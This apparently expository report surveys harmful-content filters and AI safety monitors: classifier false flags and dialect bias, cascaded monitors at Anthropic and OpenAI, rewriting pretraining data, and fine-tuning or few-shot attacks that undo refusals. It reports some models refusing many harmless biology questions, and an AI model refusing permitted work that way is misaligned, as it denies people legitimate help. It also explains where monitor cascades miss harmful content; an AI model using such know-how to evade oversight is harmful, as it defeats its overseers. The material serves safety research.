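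The results by category fit the idea that harmless text is flagged because it shares a subject with harmful text. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.89 on sexual content but only 0.73 on hate and violence. A page full of explicit sexual terms is usually pornography, but violent terms may well come from a news report. Mendu and colleagues trace many of the errors on hate and violence to what they call reporting pages, which describe an attack or repeat a hateful statement without endorsing it.

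Mendu and colleagues also trained a small filter, HarmFormer, with 149 million parameters, on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o. It scored an F1 of 0.85 on a test set that GPT-4o had also labelled, so the score measures agreement with GPT-4o. Its precision was 0.92 on sexual content and 0.59 on hate and violence. Most of its false flags were reporting pages, which GPT-4o had also had trouble labelling, and the researchers think some of HarmFormer's errors came from GPT-4o's labels.

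The comparison of HarmFormer with Llama Guard 3 covered only short texts, from a public set of 1,680 released by OpenAI. With its standard instructions, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.81, and wrongly flagged roughly 29% of the harmless texts. HarmFormer had slightly higher recall, 0.84, and wrongly flagged about 21%. When Llama Guard was given descriptions of the categories and two examples of each, its precision rose to 0.64, the same as HarmFormer's, and its recall fell to 0.78. So a better explanation of the policy can make a labeler of the same size somewhat better at distinguishing harmful from harmless text.

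### Dialects and minority groups

Filters wrongly flag text by or about some groups more often than others. The best-known evidence comes from C4, whose makers dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this step, and used a model to guess each page's dialect. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

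The dialect model was trained on tweets and may make mistakes on web pages. Some of the removed pages were sexual or offensive, so 42% is not a false-flag rate. Still, when Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were more closely associated with removal than words for race or ethnicity. The team read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay".

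A word list flags a word no matter who uses it. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a slur that some Black speakers use among themselves without offence. A trained classifier could in principle do better, but the mistake is often in its training data. According to *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), the datasets used to train toxic-language classifiers often link the toxic label to African American English and to mentions of minorities. In the earlier arithmetic, a/b is too high for the word "gay" because it appears in many abusive comments and too few ordinary ones in the training data.

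*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in Perspective. A language model continued tweets in African American English and White-aligned English, up to 25 times each, and Perspective scored the results. At least one continuation scored as toxic for 72% of the African American English tweets and 59% of the White-aligned ones. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. This suggests that Perspective is biased, though the human sample was small.

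The same team found that a larger share of flags were false as real toxicity became rarer. After they heavily filtered a model's training data and outputs, people judged most of the remaining high-scoring text to be harmless. The precision formula predicts this. The model with the most strictly filtered training data still produced some text that scored above 0.5, and 30.2% of that text contained the word "gay".

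Some filters remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several filters on web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of real, named people each one removed. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among people who belong to minorities or have origins in formerly colonised countries, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. A fastText classifier trained on toxic comments removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women, three times the share for Western men. Perspective showed hardly any gap, at 0.13% for women and 0.11% for men.

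Not all of these removals are mistakes. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five for Western women in the whole sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check which of the removed sentences were harmful, so their study does not establish how often removal was a mistake. They also did not test dialects.

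Profanity-check, another small classifier, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, so the labels depend heavily on which classifier is used. Either at least one of them makes many mistakes, or they have learned different criteria for harmful text.

### Low thresholds and broad policies

A developer may also choose to remove harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues' ModernBERT filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents at their usual threshold of 0.0105, and 2.02% when they tried 0.5. The lower threshold thus removed about 2.6 million more documents, which ModernBERT had scored as more likely harmless than harmful. The team accepted this in order to miss less harmful text. Welbl and colleagues also varied the threshold, using Perspective as the labeler each time, and kept 85% of C4 at 0.2, 57% at 0.1 and 22% at 0.05. Perspective's scores are meant to be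 probabilities, so the strictest setting discarded pages that had a 94% chance of being harmless.

Raising the threshold can show whether harmless text is flagged because the threshold is too low or because the labeler understands the text poorly. If the labeler gives harmful texts much higher scores than harmless ones, false flags will fall quickly while recall hardly changes. If it gives both similar scores, recall will fall along with the false flags, and only a better labeler will help. Llama Guard's verdicts on the *Hitman* question don't show which problem occurred there, since the small model's score could have been just over the threshold.

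A broad policy can remove useful text at any threshold. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues removed included a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and a study of patients with hepatitis B. The filter was meant to remove knowledge close to the hazardous kind, so a virology paper can fit the policy even if it is useful to medicine and a doctor would say it was flagged by mistake. A more capable labeler would apply the same policy more consistently and could remove more such papers.

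Refusals by large models suggest how much a policy can affect whether harmless text is flagged. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 risky biology questions and 144 harmless ones, all written by experts. Many of the harmless questions were on subjects close to the boundary with risky ones. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%, and the ones they refused were concentrated near that boundary. Both also refused more than 95% of the risky questions. They are far more capable than any small filter, so caution is a likelier explanation for their refusals of harmless questions than a lack of knowledge about biology. This evidence is limited because the study also counted refusals by separate filters that a company runs around its model, and those filters may be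 small.

Marshall and colleagues favor narrower restrictions. They want developers to keep only the most dangerous topics out of training data, and to let verified researchers ask about ordinary dual-use methods. They also report a case in which stricter screening had little effect on harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, the share of risky questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and nearly all of the later refusals came from the service around the model. The share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

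## Sending hard cases to a larger model

A developer who can't afford to run a large labeler on everything can run it on a small share of the items. In a *cascade*, a cheap model scores every item, those below a threshold pass as harmless, and a larger model classifies the rest. The keyword list and ModernBERT filter in *Deep Ignorance* form a cascade, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have built cascades to screen conversations with their models.

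### What a cascade costs

If the first stage costs C₁ per item, the second costs C₂, and the first stage passes on (or *escalates*) a share f of the items, then the average cost per item is

cost = C₁ + f × C₂.

Cunningham and colleagues, who used this formula at Anthropic, count only harmless items in f because they assume harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper that Anthropic published in January 2026, describes one system whose first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If C₂ is 1, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total. Escalating fewer items would save little, since the total can't fall below 0.33 even if f is zero, so saving more would require a first stage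 that uses less compute.

### Why misses matter more than false flags in the first stage

In a cascade, the larger model never receives the items that the first stage clears, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first stage's recall, however capable the larger model is. A false flag in the first stage does much less harm because the larger model can clear it. The developer pays for one extra call to the larger model, and in live traffic the user may wait a little longer.

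The trade-off is lopsided in the invented corpus from earlier, which has 1,000 harmful documents in a million. Suppose the second stage has 95% recall and a 1% false-flag rate, the first stage costs 2% as much to run, and the two models make mistakes independently.

| First-stage recall | First-stage false-flag rate | Cost, relative to the second stage on everything | Harmful documents caught | Harmless documents removed |
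| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% | 3% | 760 | 100 |
| 95% | 5% | 7% | 903 | 500 |
| 99% | 20% | 22% | 941 | 1,998 |
| No first stage | – | 100% | 950 | 9,990 |

At the loosest setting, the first stage wrongly flags one harmless document in five. That would be far too many to remove, but the first stage only sends the documents it flags to the large model. The cascade still costs less than a quarter as much as using the large model alone, and it catches nearly as many harmful documents.

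The cascade also removes far fewer harmless documents than the large model would by itself, because the filter removes a document only if both models flag it. This benefit assumes that the two models make independent mistakes. Both could easily flag a harmless virology paper, and if the small model wrongly flags every harmless document that the large model does, the cascade removes just as many harmless documents as the large model alone. Shared mistakes matter less for harmful documents, because if the large model would have missed a document anyway, clearing it at the first stage adds no further error.

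The harmful documents that the first stage misses are as hard to count as any other filter's misses, because even at the loosest setting only about one in 80,000 cleared documents would be harmful. A developer could have the larger model check a sample of cleared documents, but this would reveal only the misses that the larger model recognises.

### How much a perfect choice could gain

A cascade can escalate the items on which a larger model would correct a smaller one, rather than those that look most harmful. Lee and colleagues aimed to do this with the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. They tested them on 1,689 prompts with responses, 282 of them harmful, from the public dataset WildGuardMix. For the latest version of the paper, they fixed errors in how they had formatted the small model's input and reran every experiment.

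The table includes a hypothetical "perfect choice", which uses the larger model's verdict only where the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. The counts follow from the published precision and recall.

| Labeler | Harmful items caught | Harmful items missed | False flags | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 187 | 95 | 89 | 0.670 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 175 | 107 | 37 | 0.709 |
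| Perfect choice between them | 209 | 73 | 22 | 0.815 |

The perfect choice between the two models' verdicts is wrong only where both models are wrong. It uses the larger model's verdict on 89 items, or 5.27% of the total. It does better than the larger model alone because the small model is right on 49 items that the larger one gets wrong, including 34 harmful items that the larger one misses.

The 0.815 is best read as an upper bound on what any method of choosing between the two models' verdicts could achieve. A real system could reach it only by luck, because choosing perfectly requires knowing which model is right, and therefore whether the item is harmful. A system that already knew this would not need either model. Finding the 5.27% of items also requires running both models on everything, so that figure does not measure how much computation the method needs.

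The same counts show that an ordinary cascade can do badly if its first stage has low recall. If the 8-billion-parameter model reviewed only what the 1-billion-parameter model flagged at its default threshold, the pair would catch 153 of the 282 harmful items and wrongly flag 22 harmless ones. The F1 would be 0.670, the same as for the small model alone. The cascade would remove most of the small model's false flags but miss 129 harmful items, more than either model misses by itself. A lower first-stage threshold would recover some of them.

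### Why the small model's uncertainty is not enough

An obvious way to find the hard cases is to escalate whatever the small model is unsure about. Lee and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy. If the small model gives an item a probability q of being harmful, the entropy is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H is 1 when q is one half and falls to 0 as q approaches 0 or 1. The team escalated items with H above 0.5, that is, those with q between about 0.11 and 0.89.

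They compared this rule with SafeRoute, a small neural network trained to choose which items to send to the larger model. SafeRoute uses the small model's internal activity at the last word of the text, which the small model has already computed to classify the text, so it adds little compute. They trained it on examples from WildGuardMix, labelling each one 1 if the small model was wrong and the larger one right, and 0 otherwise. Few examples were labelled 1, so they also had a language model paraphrase each example seven times.

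The team scored each method by *routing F1*, which measures how well it picks out the items that only the larger model labels correctly. Escalating any other item counts as a false positive. Averaged over six test sets, the uncertainty rule scored 0.35 and SafeRoute scored 0.50. Calibrating the small model's probabilities with any of three standard methods lowered the uncertainty rule's score to between 0.26 and 0.31.

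Lee and colleagues explain that the small model's uncertainty correlates with its errors but gives no information about the larger model. Many uncertain items are ones that the small model gets right or that the larger model also gets wrong, so escalating them is wasted effort. The rule also misses items that the small model is confidently wrong about. These could well include texts full of specialist terms that the model doesn't know, though the study did not test this.

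The difference in the final labels was smaller than the routing scores suggest:

| Method | Average F1 on harm, six test sets |
| --- | --- |
| Small model only | 0.672 |
| Uncertainty rule | 0.739 |
| Larger model only | 0.750 |
| SafeRoute | 0.755 |
| Perfect choice | 0.824 |

SafeRoute roughly matched the larger model while sending it 19.7% of items, and recovered a little over half of the possible gain. It beat the uncertainty rule by only 0.016, but was also faster. On a set of 1,699 prompts, the small model took 11.0 seconds, SafeRoute 25.2, the uncertainty rule 30.9 and the larger model 50.8. Running both models on every prompt, as the perfect choice requires, took 63.0 seconds.

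SafeRoute can escalate an item that the small model would have labelled harmless, so it avoids one weakness of the ordinary cascade. But it relies on the small model's internal activity and has no direct information about the larger model's knowledge. Adding the larger model's internal activity improved the choice of which items to escalate, but made the system slower than running the larger model alone. Replacing the small model's activity with that of ModernBERT, a separate encoder, made SafeRoute overfit badly. The researchers suggest that a separate encoder can't capture the gaps in the small guard model's knowledge.

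### Anthropic's two-stage tests

Cunningham and colleagues also tested cascades in their experiment comparing five sizes of classifier for questions about biological weapons. They used their best-performing large classifier as the second stage and varied the first. The best first stages were the classifier with a single retrained layer and the probe that keeps a running average of its scores. Either one reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection. When the whole system had to use less than 5% of the large classifier's computation, the probe was the better choice because it needs almost no computation to run.

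At some settings the cascade slightly outperformed the large classifier alone. The team attributes this to uncorrelated errors. With a low enough threshold, the first stage clears many more harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged than harmful prompts that the large classifier would have caught. The same effect made the perfect choice in Lee and colleagues' study better than the larger guard model, but here a real system achieved it without the true labels.

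The gain may not carry over to live use. The team measured it on a fixed set of prompts and warns that people seeking harmful answers may find it easier to get past the weaker first stage.

A cascade can do worse than its first stage alone if the first-stage threshold is too high. The tested version treated everything below the threshold as harmless and ignored the first-stage score for everything above it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest combining the scores from both stages, or letting the first stage label the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and pass on only the uncertain ones.

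### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also combines scores, and reports results from live traffic. The paper compares four systems that guard Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first is Anthropic's previous generation, which used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The second is a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, and the other two are cascades.

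To test them, Anthropic paid people to look for ways to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The last column shows how many methods worked on more than five of the eight.

| System | Compute, relative to previous generation | Live traffic refused | Serious failures found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
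| First cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final cascade | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The first cascade is the one in the worked example above. It costs 5.4 times less than the single classifier, but the cascade design accounts for only part of that saving. Anthropic also built the second stage on a newer model with a more efficient pipeline, which alone made that stage three times cheaper. The cascade design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts about 2.3, but the figures it uses for the first stage's cost and the escalated share are approximate.

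The final cascade replaces the first stage with a linear probe on the guarded model's own activity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the compute required using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion. With C₁ close to zero, the total compute is little more than f × C₂. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system used about an eighth as much compute as the first cascade and a fortieth as much as the single classifier.

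For escalated conversations, the system averages the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the second-stage classifier at 45%. In tests on about 7,000 recorded conversations, a probe combined with a small classifier let through fewer harmful answers than two classifiers combined, even though the two classifiers cost more to run. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. A second labeler that makes different mistakes can therefore be more useful than a more expensive one.

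Anthropic ran the final cascade on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated one query in 18, and would have refused all of those if used alone at the same threshold. The full cascade would have refused one query in 2,000 (0.05%), or about one in 110 of those escalated. It therefore classified almost all of the escalated queries as harmless.

The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. That comparison favors the final system, because the previous generation refused only 0.073% in the paper's own table, and the first cascade refused less than the final one. The evidence for better protection is also thin, and much weaker than the evidence for the reduction in compute. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, and at the first cascade's failure rate they would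 have found between one and two.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's first tier has a simpler job than Anthropic's. It decides only whether a piece of text is about biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether the text is dangerous. This suits a small labeler, which can recognise a text's subject more reliably than its intent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the monitor checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answers. The card gives the error rates of both tiers:

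| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related text. About a quarter of the text it escalated was not about biology, which uses some extra compute without blocking any answers. The reasoning monitor's false flags block legitimate answers, and OpenAI accepts some of them to get higher recall.

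OpenAI measured the two recall figures on different kinds of examples, so their product, about 80%, is not the recall of the whole system. It tested the topic classifier on text resembling live traffic, with machine-made labels. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples labelled by biology experts, including some that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor probably catches a larger share of ordinary dangerous requests. The topic classifier's 96% is its recall on biology in general, and its recall on dangerous biology could be higher or lower.

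OpenAI reused both models for GPT-5 and repeated the figures in that system card without retesting the models. In February 2026, the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, described a similar monitor for cybersecurity, with a first tier that OpenAI calls "high-recall cyber detection". For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI specified a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement. The monitor descriptions in the GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 cards don't give recall for either tier, so outsiders can't tell whether the cybersecurity version misses more or less than the biology one.

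A topic classifier saves compute only if most traffic is off-topic. If nearly all of a service's users are biologists, f is close to 1 and the reasoning model must process almost all of the traffic. Coding assistants may have a milder version of this problem with cybersecurity, which overlaps with a lot of ordinary programming.

The second tier doesn't always need to be as large as possible. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the model can take a lot of time and compute, but the 20-billion-parameter version performed as well as the 120-billion-parameter version on two public moderation tests. Both had an F1 of 0.829 on one test, and on the other the smaller version scored 0.799 and the larger one 0.793. These tests cover general moderation, so a larger model might still do better on specialist biology.

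### Cascades for training data

The formula gives less favourable results for a pretraining corpus, where a probe on a large model loses its compute advantage. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list escalated about 8% of documents. If those documents are of average length, reviewing them with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 5.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 18% of the compute used to train the study's language model. To keep review within 1% of training compute, the first stage could escalate at most about 0.44% of the corpus, and a filter that selective would probably miss much more of the content it should catch. Reviewing the same 8% with an 8-billion-parameter model would add about 2% to training compute.

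## Rewriting harmful text with a model

A filter that deletes a document also deletes whatever was useful in it. A cautious filter may flag a page about the history of lynching because it is disturbing, but a model trained without such pages will learn less history. Some developers therefore use a language model, here called the *rewriter*, to turn flagged text into a safer version that keeps the facts and adds context.

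False flags do less damage when flagged text is rewritten, because a harmless page is altered instead of removed. Rewriting also adds new ways for a weak model to fail. If the labeler misses a harmful text, it doesn't get rewritten. If the labeler catches it, the rewriter may still leave the hazard in, or it may lose or distort the content that made the text worth keeping.

### How Safety Pretraining sorts its data

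The fullest public account of this approach is by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored 600 billion tokens of web text from 0 to 5 and used the results to train language models with 1.7 billion parameters. The scale is broad. Mild swearing gets a 1, amateur medical advice a 2, and hate speech or instructions for illegal acts a 5. The score determines what happens to a text:

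| Score | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Kept as it is |
| 1 to 3 | Rewritten with added context |
| 4 or 5 | Turned into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short articles on the ethics of such requests |

Two models scored every text, and the team used the higher score. One was Qwen2.5-7B, which followed a written scoring guide. The other was gte-base, a 137-million-parameter encoder that the team fine-tuned. The paper is inconsistent about the encoder's training data. The abstract describes 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, but the methods section names GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. An appendix lists a training mixture of 39,000 texts, 9,000 of them from collections of toxic posts.

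The team tested the labelers on held-out web text that GPT-4o-mini had scored, so the figures below measure agreement with that model.

| Labeler | Parameters | F1, averaged over the scores | Recall, texts scored 1 or more | Recall, texts scored 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gte-base, fine-tuned | 137 million | 0.411 | 77.5% | 68.2% |
| gte-large, fine-tuned | 434 million | 0.453 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
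| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 7 billion | 0.349 | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 8 billion | 0.328 | 90.1% | 78.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | – | 10.4% | 26.5% |
| gte-base and Qwen2.5-7B, higher score | – | 0.362 | 95.4% | 74.8% |

Llama Guard's low recall probably comes from its policy, since its hazard list doesn't cover mild swearing. The combined labeler misses 4.6% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or more, and those enter the training data unchanged. If its two models made independent mistakes, it would miss only about 2.4%, so the models tend to miss the same texts. The lower recall at a score of 3 matters less, because a text scored 2 instead of 3 gets the same treatment.

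Taking the higher of two scores also increases false flags, and the prompted models already produced many. In trials, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets, for "illegal activity". If that model had been the labeler, the pipeline would have rewritten the worksheets as a lesson on a sensitive subject.

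### What the rewriter kept and lost

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the text, producing about 100 billion tokens. Its prompts specified formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between parent and child, usually for a middle-school audience. The model had to keep all the central ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read on its own. These demands conflict, and a model can easily satisfy the last one by leaving out content.

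In early trials, even a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, often skipped critical information when asked to summarise a text's main points without explicit details. A revised prompt led to wordy rewrites that still had gaps. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked much better. Maini and colleagues tried rewriters from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and chose the 8-billion one for its balance of speed, fluency and depth, but they published no scores for the others. Speed was a serious constraint because writing 100 billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 1.4 × 10²² with a 70-billion one.

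The paper's example shows how content gets lost. The original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It gives the number of victims and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism. The paper prints only part of this conversation, and that part leaves out the place, the year, the number of victims and the souvenir trade. It also describes the victims as "hanging from trees", though the original text mentions no trees.

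To check the finished rewrites, the team counted how often they contained phrases from a list of harmful terms, such as "credit card fraud" and "nerve agent". The phrases were much rarer than in the original web text. Some remained, as the team wanted, because an explanation of a harm has to name it. A phrase count can't distinguish text about a harm from text that promotes it. It also can't detect a dangerous procedure described in other words, or a fact that the rewrite left out.

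### Safety results for each variant

To compare the variants, the team trained a model on each, taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. All the models refused nearly every harmful request before this fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning of this kind tends to make models refuse less often, so afterwards the team measured each model's *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests it complied with.

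| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average on nine standard tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewrites | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| The same, plus ethics articles | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Training only on text scored as safe made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests than training on everything. Maini and colleagues attribute this to a model trained without harmful material not learning how to respond to it. Adding the rewrites lowered the compliance rate by 10.2 percentage points, more than either later addition did, although Maini and colleagues credit the ethics articles with the largest gain. Inserting a warning token into unsafe passages during pretraining lowered the rate to about 8%.

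It isn't clear how much of the 10.2 points came from rewriting *harmful* text, because the rewrites are full of warnings and moral explanations, and the ablation had no variant with harmless pages rewritten in the same classroom style. The timing of safety interventions also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the data sources and interventions fixed and changed only when the interventions began. With ordinary text generation, models were often most robust if they first trained on safe text alone for 20% to 60% of pretraining.

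The standard tests roughly indicate whether the rewrites preserved knowledge. The average score rose slightly, but the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.2% with raw text to 34.6% with only the safe text and 33.0% with the rewrites added. This drop is consistent with lost facts, though differences this small may be due to chance.

### The *Deep Ignorance* tests

O'Brien and colleagues ran harsher attacks on two of these 1.7-billion-parameter models, the baseline and one trained on data "filtered for toxic and harmful text". In one attack, they fine-tuned both models on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. In the other, a *few-shot* attack, they put such examples in the prompt. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to 250 new harmful requests for willingness and correctness.

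The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to the few-shot attack. O'Brien and colleagues had expected something like this. They argue that filtering can keep precise knowledge, such as laboratory methods, out of a model, but can't durably prevent tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to comply, because a model can pick these up from a few examples. They caution that larger models may behave differently.

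Their description of the filtered model fits the variant trained only on text scored 0 better than the variants that included rewrites. If they used that variant, the result agrees with Maini and colleagues' own finding that deletion alone backfires, and rewriting remains untested against these attacks. If they used the full version, rewriting gave little protection against a determined attacker.

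O'Brien and colleagues also tried using rewriting to make the proxy knowledge harder to recover. They had a model replace the advanced details in biology papers with plausible errors, and added the results to the last phase of training. This did not improve on filtering alone. It slightly impeded fine-tuning attacks as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on other tests it was more likely to raise the model's score than to lower it. One possible reason is that even false text about a subject makes a model better at guessing the answers to questions about it.

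### Does a larger rewriter do better?

No public study appears to have varied the rewriter's size on weapons-related or other technical text. The closest direct evidence concerns offensive language. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on rewriting 1,556 insulting or vulgar Chinese texts to remove the offence but keep the anger. The team counted how many of the toxic words marked by human annotators remained, and used a fine-tuned classifier to check whether each rewrite was still toxic.

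| Rewriter | Parameters | Toxic words removed | Rewrites judged non-toxic | Similarity to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 73.4% | 68.4% | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 83.5% | 74.4% | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 89.3% | 77.8% | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 94.3% | 78.3% | 94.4 |
| Llama 3, smaller | 3 billion | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.6 |
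| Llama 3, larger | 8 billion | 83.4% | 74.1% | 92.6 |

As the Qwen models increased in size, the share of toxic words they left in fell from about 27% to 6%, though the two largest use only part of their parameters for each token. Size made no difference between the two Llama models. The smallest Qwen model had the highest similarity score, probably because it changed the text the least. A developer who judged rewriters by similarity alone would therefore have picked the model that left in the most toxic words.

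Wang and colleagues conclude that modern models can rewrite fluently, and that the hard part is recognising subtle offence. In conversations with several turns, where an insult may depend on an earlier remark, fewer than 56% of the rewrites by GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, two of the strongest models tested, were judged non-toxic. Weak rewriters can also change the tone. A classifier labelled about 21% of Llama's rewrites as polite, compared with 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. People preferred a rewrite that kept the original feeling to a polite one in 79 of 100 comparisons.

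In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a hate-speech dataset with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older language model, on the rewritten text. Larger rewriters generally made GPT2-XL less toxic, while text quality stayed about the same.

The rewriting method also had a large effect. With a prompt alone, the 3-billion-parameter rewriter left GPT2-XL with a 48% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The team then added a small model trained on hate speech and, at each step, lowered the probability of the words that this model favoured. The chance fell to 26%, and the rewrites were as similar to the originals as before.

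The full method generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the highest value of

score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity,

where a toxicity classifier and an embedding model supply the two measurements and λ is 0.5. This suits insults, because the harm is in the wording. It would work badly for a dangerous procedure, where the harm is in the content. A polite rewrite that kept every step might have a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.95, for a score of 0.965. One that removed the steps might have a similarity of 0.60 and score only 0.79, so the method would keep the dangerous version.

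### Indirect evidence from ordinary web text

Developers also rewrite harmless web pages to make them better training material, but the benefit of using a larger rewriter soon levels off. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data company DatologyAI tested Llama rewriters of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on their output averaged 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% on standard tests, compared with 45.5% for models trained on ordinary web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3 to turn web pages into mathematics problems. The average test score (out of 100) rose from 13.8 with a 270-million-parameter rewriter to 15.3 with 1 billion, then fell to 14.8 with 27 billion.

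One exception was their prompt asking the rewriter to reason about a document and plan before improving it. With that prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model did better (14.6) than the 1-billion one (13.7). Maini and colleagues' prompts also impose several requirements at once, so safety rewriting may need a larger model than simple reformatting.

These averages are also a poor measure of a rewriter's accuracy. Niklaus and colleagues got their best training data from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, although only 68% of the SmolLM2 mathematics problems they checked had complete solutions. A Qwen3 model of the same size completed all of its solutions but produced worse data, apparently because its output was repetitive. Varied text can make up for missing steps when the goal is a higher average, but a safety rewriter fails on any document where it omits a warning or keeps a step it should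 have removed.

A direct test on technical text would need two sets of questions about each source paper, one on the hazardous details and one on the harmless science. A reader of a good rewrite could answer only the second set. Repeating the test with rewriting models of several sizes would show at which sizes they start to leave in hazardous details or lose harmless science.

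## How labelling errors affect the model trained on the filtered data

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that adding their most accurate labeler to a filter made the filter worse. The filter was meant to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data. On their test documents, prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat a much smaller fine-tuned model, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94. The team then pretrained language models on the filtered data and measured what those models knew.

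They trained the models from scratch in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number of examples. For multiple-choice tests with four options, they reported

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%),

where 25% is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that it left the model guessing.

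Filtering with the small fine-tuned model alone lowered the trained model's relative score on WMDP's CBRN questions. Also flagging documents that matched a list of dangerous names did not consistently improve the result, perhaps because the small model already caught most of them. Adding Sonnet as a second step removed the benefit, and the trained model scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

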